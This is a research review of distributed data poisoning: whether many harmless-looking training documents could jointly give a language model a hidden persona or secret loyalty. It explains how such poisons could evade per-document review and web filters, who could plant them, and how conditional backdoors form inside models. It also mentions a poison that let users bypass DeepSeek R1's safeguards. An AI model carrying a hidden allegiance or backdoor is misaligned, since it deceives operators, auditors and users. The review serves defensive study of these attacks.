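# Data poisoning by scattered evidence: can a model be given a hidden persona or allegiance through documents that are each harmless?

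## What a poison spread across many documents is

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker plants text, images or code where the model's developer will collect it, so that training produces the behaviour the attacker wants. The target here is a language model, which learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Most known poisons for such models are documents that show or describe the unwanted behaviour, so someone who read one of them closely could see that something was wrong with it.

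A distributed poison is a set of training documents that each look harmless and do not state the attacker's aim, but together push the model towards it. This depends on an ability that researchers have observed in language models, which can combine weak evidence from many training documents to learn a fact or rule that appears in none of them. It is much less clear that an attacker could use this ability to give a model a persona (a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short character description can sum up) or an allegiance to some person, company or state.

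### Training and poisoning

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, to adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside it) so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). Post-training turns the result into an assistant. Part of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, chosen dataset. Companies also fine-tune finished models for their own work. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran the whole sequence at a small scale. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, fine-tuned them on example requests and answers, trained them to favour the better of two responses, and finally rewarded them for command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

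A distributed poison works through training, which changes the model's weights and so affects every later conversation. A model can also learn from text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If a user pastes a contract into a chat, for example, the model can answer questions about it, but the next conversation starts without the contract. Training documents don't appear in the prompt, so when a poisoned model misbehaves, there is no suspicious text there to inspect.

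*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the poisoning of deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment on image recognition, in which stickers on stop signs in the training pictures led the model to misclassify them. The sticker is a trigger, a cue in the input, and a backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Early attacks on language models used short strings such as "cf" as triggers. The review distinguishes data poisoning, where the victim trains the model in their own way on bad data, from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training procedure. It also covers a forerunner of the distributed poison, the "clean label" attack, in which a human judge would find every altered example correctly labelled.

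### Three tests

A set of documents counts as a distributed poison if it passes three tests:

- No document states the attacker's aim.
- Each document passes review on its own.
- Together, the documents change the model's behaviour.

The review test is easy to pass if the reviewer is a keyword filter, and much harder if it is a person who already knows what the attacker wants. The behaviour test compares two models that are identical except that only one was trained on the documents. The change in behaviour must also come from the set as a whole, because if one document caused all of it, there was no need to spread the evidence.

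The standard harmless example comes from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which renamed Paris "City 50337" and wrote thousands of short exchanges, each giving the distance or direction between that city and a known one. One exchange puts City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney, which is true of every point on a circle around Sydney. A distance to a second city narrows the location to at most two points, and a third distance normally settles which one is right. The paper used only known cities at least 2,000 km from Paris, so that no document revealed the location by naming a nearby city. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its food, though not reliably.

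The unstated fact, that City 50337 is Paris, is the latent, and each distance is a fragment, a small part of the evidence for it. The paper calls what the model does inductive out-of-context reasoning, which means inferring a latent from many separate training examples and using it later with none of those examples in the prompt. Any one document would look like dull geography to a reviewer, but a reviewer with thirty of them and an atlas could find Paris in a few minutes. The fact is therefore hidden only from people and programs that look at one document at a time. The example also doesn't involve anyone's interests, and learning where a place is differs greatly from learning whom to serve.

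### What it is not

Several better-studied attacks look like a distributed poison from a distance, and evidence about them does not automatically carry over.

Some of the strongest results concern documents that openly describe the behaviour the attacker wants. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing a poison for an agent, a model that runs commands on a computer. Some documents imitated a conversation in which the agent met the trigger and replied with the attacker's command, while others stated the same rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a software change. The prose version mostly worked better. With poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining data, their largest model, at 4 billion weights, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests that contained an everyday trigger, even though its post-training data was clean. A filter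 that looks for chat transcripts would miss the prose documents. But each one contains the complete rule, so a reviewer could find the attack by asking the right question about any one of them.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) is a borderline case. Small models were trained on texts that favoured one company over a rival, on grounds such as reliability or cost. The models shifted towards the favoured company, though less so after instruction tuning. An opinion about cars or aircraft is harmless enough that no reviewer would reject it as an attack. But each text already contains the preference that the attacker wants the model to have, so the model doesn't have to infer it by combining documents. The experiment is therefore better evidence about repetition than about inference.

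A conventional backdoor also repeats its trigger. If a thousand documents share one odd string, the repetition teaches the model the association, but it also lets anyone who finds one document search for the rest. One trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiments was a run of ten rare characters. A more ordinary one was a file path containing a company's name, and it worked on paths that had never appeared in the poison, so even a backdoor need not depend on one exact string. The fragments of a distributed poison need not share any string. An attacker could still want to use both techniques, scattering the evidence to teach the model a behaviour and adding a trigger to control when it appears.

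In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for bears, writes data unrelated to that trait, such as lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on the data picks up the trait. To investigate what carries the signal, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number came up. In small models from Pythia, a family of open research models, this kept between 40% and 92% of the effect.

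Subliminal learning meets the three tests if they are read literally, because no list of numbers states the aim, each list would pass review, and together the lists change the student. It differs from a distributed poison in the kind of evidence it uses. A person could work out where a city is from the distances, as the model does, but nobody could infer a favourite animal from the numbers. Subliminal data also has to come from a model that already has the trait, whereas a person could write out distances by hand. Earlier work suggested that teacher and student must start from the same initial weights, which would be a problem for an outsider who does not know what model the victim is training. Tang and colleagues got transfer without that condition, but usually far less of it. Among students that outscored every control, the median rise in the probability of naming the target animal was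 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed.

A false claim can also be split into pieces that a model puts together while it answers. Many systems search a collection of documents when they receive a question and place the results in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a false answer across passages in such a collection. No single passage contains the answer, but a model that receives them together can deduce it. They report a success rate above 80%, helped somewhat by extra text optimised to make the passages seem authoritative.

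This attack is the closest in logic to a distributed poison, but the model combines the pieces in its prompt rather than in its weights. Once the passages are removed from the collection, the next answer is clean. A defender can inspect everything the model was reading, and Zhang and colleagues propose processing each retrieved document separately so that the model cannot combine them. A developer cannot isolate documents this way during training, because the purpose of training is to learn from many documents at once.

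### Who could plant one

In *AI Integrity*, a study of hidden tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider states, insiders, terrorist groups and AI systems with their own goals as possible attackers, and think states are the most likely. For a poison spread across many documents, the attacker's access matters at least as much as their motive.

Pretraining data comes mostly from the web, where anyone can post. Graf and colleagues estimated how often public comments would reach the training data by simulating the insertion of test comments into stored copies of web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages, text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far survived the filters. Together, these rates give an attempt on a random page a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. That chance is small but not negligible,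 given that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training corpus. However, someone who posts fragments this way cannot choose which of them get through, which is why Banerjee and Aarne call pretraining poisoning a "spray and pray" operation. A poison whose fragments have to work together may therefore arrive incomplete.

Some people are already trying this with cruder material. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a data-poisoning Reddit group with 46,000 followers and reports that such groups once caused DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary probably relies on pages retrieved for that search, so the episode may not have involved training.

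A supplier of fine-tuning data is in a better position, because the dataset is small and the supplier decides what goes into it. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, has over 100,000 public datasets, according to Fendley and colleagues. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats both datasets and model checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, as routes an attacker could use to hijack a coding agent. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on particular tasks, covers poisons that make a model insert a chosen year, animal, place or name into its answers. In the harder variant, the target is any member of a category, such as any country in Central America, so the model has to generalise rather than just memorise a word.

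Large developers keep most of their post-training data private, and according to Banerjee and Aarne an attacker generally needs an insider to reach it. One exception they mention is the ratings that users give to answers, where a company trains on those. An insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them, but may have an easier method that requires no poisoned data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, points out that if a company cannot reliably stop someone from swapping its deployed model for another one, the swap is probably the easiest way to get a secretly loyal AI. Harmless-looking documents would therefore be most useful to an insider at a well-defended company that records and checks all its training data. An outsider has reason to use them because anything posted on the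 web has to get past filters that somebody else controls.

### Why an allegiance, and why a hidden one

An allegiance, or secret loyalty, is a model's hidden disposition to favour a particular person, company or state, called the principal. Under the definition in *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, someone has intentionally caused the model to advance the principal's interests, and nobody has told its operators, auditors or users. The loyalty may affect the model's behaviour only when a password appears, or whenever a conversation offers a chance to help the principal. It may consist of one fixed action or leave the choice of action to the model.

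The broader kinds set a loyalty apart from an ordinary backdoor. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that a backdoor attacker specifies a behaviour, while a loyalty attacker specifies a goal and leaves the model to work out what would serve it. To do that, the model has to know who the principal is and what they want, recognise opportunities to act, and judge whether acting on them is too risky. Scattered documents would therefore have to convey, or at least bring together, much more information than the name of a city.

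An attacker would want all this hidden because an open allegiance is easier to deal with. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can possibly handle a loyalty that a company writes into its model's published rules. They cannot address a loyalty that nobody knows about. A constant lean is also easy to find, as Banerjee and Aarne note about political bias, because evaluators only have to keep asking about sensitive topics. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. According to the research agenda, xAI acknowledged that this was unintended and resulted from the model's knowledge of its own origins. It was therefore not a case of poisoning, but it gives an idea of what a loyalty could look like in use.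 A distributed poison would also be hidden in the training data. Even if a model came under suspicion, an investigator could read its training documents one by one and find no sign of poisoning in any of them.

### Has anyone done it?

Searches of research papers, the web and the news up to December 2026 found no public demonstration of the whole process, from harmless web documents to an allegiance in a deployed model. Somebody may have done this without publishing it.

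Each of the partial results lacks a different part of the attack. Hu and colleagues carried a poison from pretraining data through to a working agent, but their documents gave the rule away, and they planted a command rather than a persona or allegiance. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its deployed model R1, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. That text was malicious, however, and R1 gained no allegiance from it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), whose work the research agenda describes, gave Qwen-2.5 models narrow loyalties, and auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them from normal ones. But they used fine-tuning, with no web documents. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught a model during pretraining a behaviour that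 was absent from the training data. This aspect of their work most resembles a distributed poison, but their purpose was to let the owners of a dataset trace who had used it.

The research agenda lists the missing step as something to investigate. Forethought asks much the same question, whether innocuous-seeming data could give a model a password-triggered loyalty capable of sophisticated behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether poisoning pretraining data is precise enough to create such a loyalty.

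## How training turns scattered evidence into one inference

Data poisoning spread across separate documents can work only if training combines the evidence in them, as it did for City 50337. How training combines that evidence affects how many documents an attacker would need and which hidden aims the documents could convey.

### The formal set-up

In *Connecting the Dots*, every experiment starts from a latent, *z*. One procedure, φ_T, uses *z* to generate training documents, and another, φ_E, uses it to generate test questions:

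d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)  
Q ~ φ_E(z)

The questions asked after fine-tuning must differ in form from the documents, and a model should be able to answer them well only if it knows *z*. For example, being good at predicting distances to City 50337 doesn't help a model answer a question about the local food.

The model probably infers the city during training, rather than recalling the distances and working it out when someone asks about food. *Connecting the Dots* tested this indirectly by placing up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt. The model did worse on every task than it did after fine-tuning, and going from 10 documents to 200 helped little or not at all. If it can't infer the latent from documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so from documents it has to remember. However, the researchers didn't let the model reason in writing, and they had picked the tasks to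 show what fine-tuning can do.

Most of the tasks also give the latent a name, such as "City 50337", and the model can attach what it infers to that name. A persona usually has no such label in the training data. In the one task without a name, the model had to work out which two arithmetic functions had produced its data. GPT-3.5 did poorly on this task, though better than chance.

### An idealised calculation

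Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reader would combine the fragments. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, imagine a text that mentions that Mary grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French, but never gives her native language. Each detail makes it more likely that she is a native French speaker, though none proves it.

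The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A document's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that document if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. As long as the documents are independent pieces of evidence, the ideal reader just multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ

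Suppose the prior odds of a hypothesis are one to a million, and each document is 1.1 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Since 1.1 multiplied by itself 145 times is about a million, 145 documents bring the odds to even. If each document is twice as likely, 20 are enough. The probability stays low at first and then rises quickly. When each document is 1.1 times as likely, the probability is about 1% after 100 documents, 8% after 120, 50% after 145 and 92% after 170.

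A reviewer who reads one of these documents learns almost nothing from it. Someone who gave the hypothesis a 50% chance beforehand would raise that to only about 52%, and someone who started at one in a million would end at 1.1 in a million. A reviewer who multiplied the likelihood ratios of all 145 documents could reach the same conclusion as the model, and statistical detection methods are based on this.

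One task in *Connecting the Dots* comes close to this calculation. The researchers trained models on single coin flips and tested whether they could tell a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that does so 70% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by about 1.14, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the coin is the 80% one, the odds grow by about 2.6% per flip on average. According to the paper, telling the coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models often gave the wrong answer, but for 22 of the 24 models, the probabilities assigned to the two answers showed which coin the model had seen. Training had combined evidence from many flips, even where the model couldn't reliably state the result.

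### Where real training departs from the ideal

Language models combine evidence in a roughly Bayesian way when the evidence is in the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, up to 128 yes-or-no answers that fitted a particular character, such as a moral nihilist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. Without steering (a way of altering the model's internal state), their formula is:

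log odds of answering in character = b + γN^(1−α)

Here *b* is the log of the prior odds, *N* is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is a discount that makes later examples count for less. The full formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data, including the late, sudden switch. In the example above, an α of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, would raise the number of documents needed from 145 to about 21,000.

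Training is further from the ideal. Gradient descent measures how badly the model predicted a batch of text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It doesn't calculate a likelihood ratio, and it has no built-in way to recognise that documents overlap. If 145 articles paraphrase one claim, an ideal reader would treat them as little more than one piece of evidence, but gradient descent adjusts the weights for every article.

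Unlike an ideal reader, a model can draw different conclusions from the same documents depending on their order. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this by pairing cities with animals at random and inventing two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". After training on many such pairs, models could infer the animal for a new person from the city alone. They did much worse if they had seen all the animal statements before all the city statements, although they had learned the statements themselves equally well. The researchers suggest that a model learns to draw a kind of inference when it meets the consequences of facts it already knows. A shuffled mixture also worked, so an attacker might not need to control the order. The attack might still fail at some learning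 rates (the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights), because the researchers often saw this kind of inference only at certain rates.

Gradient descent can also produce inferences that the evidence doesn't support. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) taught five models where some fictitious people lived and which language a fifth of them spoke. The models then inferred the language of the others almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the real link between city and language with an arbitrary one, such as between a person's sport and their taste in music, the models often learned that too, though less reliably. A few examples of each pairing were enough. An attacker might therefore be able to use coincidences that a careful human reader wouldn't accept as evidence, but the model could also pick up associations that the attacker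 never intended.

The model might instead memorise the documents and infer nothing. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes a model that learned biographical facts with over 99% accuracy in pretraining. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it could answer almost none about the other half. This held even for a much larger model that had seen each person 1,350 times. Training on more varied descriptions of each person helped. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves a compatible result for a very simple model. In that model, fine-tuning makes stored facts usable if it covers enough of the kinds of phrasing used for them in pretraining, but can otherwise leave them unusable.

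The model may also learn something too narrow to serve the attacker. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models to show behaviours such as mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation). Models trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under other system prompts, while models trained under some more unusual prompts mostly did so only under the prompt used in training. The closer a prompt kept the model's internal state to that of its default persona, the more widely the behaviour spread. Distance from the default correlated with narrowness at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. A poison in web documents might likewise affect how the model continues web documents without changing its behaviour as an assistant.

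### Why a broad explanation can win

At least two explanations fit a thousand training examples that give distances to City 50337. Either the city is Paris, or the distances are a thousand unrelated numbers. Bayesian reasoning favors the broader explanation, Paris, if the model already gives it a decent prior probability, or if each special case counts against an explanation.

Mehri and Schütze provide the best evidence about the prior. They took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is on, and replaced the answers with random words, so that every European place went with "crab" and every Asian place with "zebra". They fine-tuned models on some of the places without revealing the rule, then tested whether a model that had learned "crab" for Paris would also give "crab" for Munich. Before fine-tuning, they measured how easily a linear probe, a very simple classifier,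 could read the continent from the model's internal representation of each place. Across 70 relations, this measure correlated with success at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could recall the original answers, how many answers and training examples there were, and how often the places appeared in pretraining text.

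A model can know a fact and still be unable to build on it. The latent in a distributed poison should therefore be something the model already represents in a form it can build on. A famous city or a familiar type of character probably qualifies, but the interests of an obscure company may not.

Earlier documents can also supply part of the prior. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German, and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. When they showed the model German answers without the name, it often identified itself as Pangolin. Vowel answers instead made it less likely to name Axolotl. But when the researchers trained models step by step to use more words beginning with vowels, the model fine-tuned on the descriptions learned to do so more readily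 than one that wasn't.

Among the characters a finished model can play, its usual assistant persona normally has the strongest prior. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on answers in the voice of a pirate captain or a noir detective, with the instruction that had produced them removed. The model gave the first words a much lower probability than it would have with the instruction, and the difference shrank over the next several dozen tokens. The paper offers a Bayesian interpretation, which it labels speculative, that the model starts with a strong prior on the assistant and shifts towards the role as evidence arrives. This shift happened within a prompt, so it doesn't show how quickly training could move the same prior.

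The cost of special cases is easiest to study in toy models. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on problems such as predicting draws from urns with different mixtures of balls. A model could memorise the urns in its training data, or it could learn to estimate the mixture in any urn. In simplified notation, their formula for which one it does is:

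log odds of memorising over generalising = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C

*N* is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorising fits the training data, and *C* is the penalty for the extra complexity that memorising requires. Early in training the penalty outweighs the better fit, so the model generalises. As training continues, the better fit can outweigh the penalty, and the model switches to memorising. With more urns there is more to memorise, which delays the switch. The formula has only three fitted parameters, yet it predicted the models' outputs closely.

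If the same holds for fragments, a large and varied set makes a model more likely to infer the latent fact behind them, while a small set repeated many times makes it more likely to memorise them. However, these experiments used urns, which are very different from personas, and the wider networks had a weaker bias against complex solutions and memorised more.

Huang and colleagues mathematically analyzed two versions of a one-layer transformer. In one, training adjusts two matrices that the model multiplies together, as in real transformers; in the other, it adjusts their product directly. Both versions can represent the same functions and fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices could infer facts it had not seen.

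A simplified table shows why. Suppose the training data establish everything except the last entry:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | ? |

When training adjusts two matrices that are multiplied together, gradient descent tends towards a product with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows of a matrix repeat each other. The nuclear norm is 2 with a 1 in the empty cell and about 2.24 with a 0, so gradient descent favors the 1, which completes the pattern. When training adjusts the product directly, gradient descent tends to keep the sum of the squared entries small. That sum is 4 with a 1 in the cell and 3 with a 0, so the cell stays at 0 and the model does not infer that Raul speaks French.

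In the full model, the strength of the inference depends on the ratio of people for whom the training data gives both facts to people for whom it gives only one. If the margin in favour of the right answer is at least 1 on all the training data, the margin on the unseen facts is at least the square root of that ratio or 1, whichever is smaller. One complete example for every three incomplete ones gives a margin of at least about 0.58. The proof holds even if the two facts have no real connection, which explains why the models also learned arbitrary links.

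Some evidence also comes from full-size models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* studies how fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. The researchers tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset. None of them reduced misbehaviour elsewhere while fitting the training data about as well or better. In that case at least, the broad change in behaviour was hard to separate from learning the task well.

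Nobody has a complete explanation of why large networks favour simple solutions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points to a proof that, in wide networks of a basic type, a disproportionately large share of the possible weight settings produce functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random search would therefore tend to find one of these functions, but it is still unknown whether practical training methods do the same. In the very simple linear networks that *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses, the relative scale of the initial weights also helps determine which kind of solution fine-tuning finds.

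### What changes inside the model

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations at one layer. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on scattered evidence often has much the same effect as adding a steering vector.

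The researchers studied Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on tasks that included hidden cities, hidden functions and a hidden taste for risk. In the risk task, the model learns to choose consistently between risky and safe options that aren't labeled as such, and then has to describe its own attitude to risk. The researchers fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Adding weights to a single layer was enough, and the best layer was 22 for risk, 15 for identifying Tokyo, and 2 for the function 3x + 2. When they added weights to every layer, the model almost completely failed to infer the functions and cities.

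Next they found that the added weights shifted the activations in nearly the same direction for almost every token, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. When they extracted this direction and used it as a steering vector, it reproduced some of the effect, though less reliably. Steering vectors they trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on every task except the one with a backdoor. For the model that had learned to play safe, the words most closely associated with the extracted direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

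Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the original model already has a representation of the latent that it uses for many purposes, and that fine-tuning pushes the model's activations towards that representation. This would explain why training on choices between gambles also changes how a model describes itself. It also fits Mehri and Schütze's finding that what a model can build on depends on how it represented things beforehand.

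The single direction is only a partial explanation. For cities and functions, the researchers added the trained vector only at the code name, so the model would still need a way to apply it in the right place. Vectors from different training runs also pointed in quite different directions and bore little resemblance to the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for "City 12345". Many vectors can apparently have the same effect, so someone checking a model for poisoning could not rely on a list of known vectors.

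Different consequences of one fact can also depend on different layers. Feng and colleagues taught OLMo-7B, an open research model, new facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and tested whether it could infer that people in his city speak Japanese. They also taught it facts such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", and asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. When they froze the first 24 layers during training, the model lost the inference about language but kept the one about the mayor. Freezing the last 8 layers did the reverse. The model learned the stated facts in both cases. A change at one layer may therefore give a model only some of the consequences of a latent.

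Zhao and colleagues replaced a fine-tuned model's activations with those of the original model, one layer at a time, and checked whether the new behaviour disappeared. The middle layers, roughly 11 to 19, had the largest effects. Behaviour that had stayed narrow depended more on the activations at the system prompt, while behaviour that had spread depended more on those at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply, which are the same in every conversation.

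In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, adding a steering vector had the same effect as raising a character's prior odds in their formula, so the model needed fewer examples before it adopted that character. If fragments in the training data act like a steering vector, they might leave a model that behaves normally by default but needs only a few examples to take on the attacker's persona. No experiment has tested this whole process, and steering had no clear effect on some models.

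A secret loyalty would often have to be conditional, and the evidence for that case is the weakest. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when a trigger was present and to play safe otherwise. Adding a single vector, whether or not the trigger was present, was enough to produce this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector may change which earlier tokens the model attends to, so that the model responds to the trigger when it is present. But the model could not report that it had a backdoor, which was the test of whether it had inferred anything beyond the task. A model trained with LoRA failed that test too, so the experiment leaves open whether a single vector can encode a latent that applies only under certain conditions.

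## What experiments show about inferring hidden facts

The five tasks in *Connecting the Dots*, including City 50337, remain the main evidence that a language model can infer a fact from documents that never state it. For each task, the researchers generated thousands of short documents from a few hidden facts and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on them.

| Task | What one document gives | What the model must infer | Training documents | Result for GPT-3.5 |
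|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance or direction between a coded city and another city | Which city the code stands for | 25,225 for five cities | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | The result of one flip | How biased the coin is | 6,000 for four coins | Probabilities showed the right bias for 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | Usually the output of a named function for one number | The formula | 96,000 for 19 functions | Wrote most of the simple formulas, failed on some |
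| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one unnamed function | Which two functions produced the data | 6,000 for two functions | Above the baseline, but poor |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden values is odd or even | Whether each value is 0 or 1 | 32,000 for eight values | About 80% probability on the correct value |

### Cities and coins

The five hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. For each one, the researchers picked 500 known cities, asked for both a distance and a direction, and worded every question in five ways. This gave 5,000 examples per hidden city, and comparisons among the hidden cities added 45 more. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance so that the model couldn't match figures it had memorised in pretraining. The 56% is an average over ten fine-tuned models. When the models had to pick a local dish from five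 options, four of them from nearby countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

These scores need a baseline because Paris is a popular guess. GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning usually refuses to say what City 50337 is, so its score is too easy to beat. For open questions, the researchers instead measured how often the fine-tuned model gave the correct answer for one code name when asked about others. A model that always answered "Paris" would score as high on this baseline as on the real test, so its score would not be evidence of learning. In the functions task, a model that knew all 19 formulas but not which name went with which would be right 1 time in 19 on average. For multiple-choice questions about cities, which GPT-3.5 does answer without fine-tuning, the researchers used its score as the baseline.

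In the coin task, the models made four passes through 1,500 documents per coin, far more than the 122 flips an ideal reader needs. But when forced to choose between a bias of 0.7 and one of 0.8, every model favored 0.8, and only how strongly it did so depended on which coin it had seen.

One reason may be that training exaggerated the biases. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time in the training data, the models predicted heads about 97% of the time, and for a 70% coin about 82%. The researchers don't know why. GPT-3.5 could also say which side a biased coin favoured and bet accordingly, but it couldn't tell a biased coin from a fair one. So the models learned the direction of a coin's bias much better than its size. If the same happens with opinions or preferences, an attacker could use weak evidence to make a model favour one side, but would have little control over how strongly.

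### Formulas and hidden values

The documents in the functions task were short Python programs. Each function had a random six-letter name, and a typical program printed the function's output for one whole number between −99 and 98. After training on only inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could often write the function's formula in code. In a separate run, it did this even for x + 883, a function that probably appeared rarely in its pretraining data.

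The model's failures were hard to predict. It gave the right definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time, but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 2 or x + 3 instead. It also struggled with formulas that both multiply and add. The researchers suggest that tokenisation, the other functions in the same training run or noise could explain the gap between such similar cases.

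Combining two inferred functions was even harder. Although the researchers had trained the models on combinations of other functions, the models beat the baseline by only 6% when they had to apply one function to the result of another, and by 20% when they had to add or subtract two results. This weakness matters more for the threat than the failure on x + 5, because a secretly loyal model would have to combine several inferred facts, such as who its principal is and what that principal wants.

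Parity is a standard example of a hard learning problem, because a single document can be almost useless. Suppose there are three hidden values, each 0 or 1, and three documents:

- A + B is odd.
- B + C is odd.
- A + B + C is even.

Any one of these leaves each value equally likely to be 0 or 1, but together they allow only A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. The real task had eight values, and each document used a sum of four to six terms. Some documents unintentionally revealed a single value, because the same value could appear more than once in a sum. For example, A + A + B + B + C is odd exactly when C is 1. If sums of each length were equally common, about 6% of the documents revealed a value like this.

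GPT-3.5 assigned about 80% probability to the correct values, compared with 50% for guessing. Meta's open model Llama 3 also beat the baseline, after training on twelve times as many examples.

In the mixture task, the functions no longer had names. The researchers picked two of five functions, and every document showed three inputs and outputs from one of the two. Someone who reads a single document can therefore work out one function, but can't tell that there is a second. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but did poorly when asked to pick the two functions from a list of five. A model can evidently fit scattered data well without being able to report what explains it. An attacker would only need the model's behaviour to carry over to new situations, even if the model couldn't report the explanation. The task hardly tested this, because its questions stayed close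 to the training format.

Getting good answers from the models often required careful prompting. In the mixture task, the researchers put an example in the training format before each question, with the outputs blanked out, because this helped. Some parity questions came with worked examples about other variables, because the models had answered 0 or 1 so often in training that they rarely gave other answers without help. For the coins, the researchers tried several ways of asking for the exact bias and kept the one that seemed to work slightly better. These choices are reasonable for testing whether an ability exists at all, but they make the scores a poor guide to how often the inferred fact would appear in ordinary use.

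### When the inference happens

Comparing fine-tuning with in-context learning, where the documents go into the prompt, suggests that GPT-3.5 inferred the hidden facts during training. With up to 200 documents in its prompt, it did no better than the baseline on the cities, coins and parity tasks, but it beat the baseline on both function tasks.

The comparison was uneven because fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples. The result also depends on the model. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, was better than GPT-3.5 at naming the cities from documents in its prompt, but still worse than fine-tuning could achieve.

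Models often infer more from facts in their prompt than from fine-tuning on the same facts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. In one test, the training sentences put a fictional celebrity's name before a description, and the model then had to choose the name that matched a description. It was nearly perfect with the sentences in its prompt and close to zero after fine-tuning on them. The prompt also worked better for combining statements such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon". It helped very little when the only fact in the training data about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

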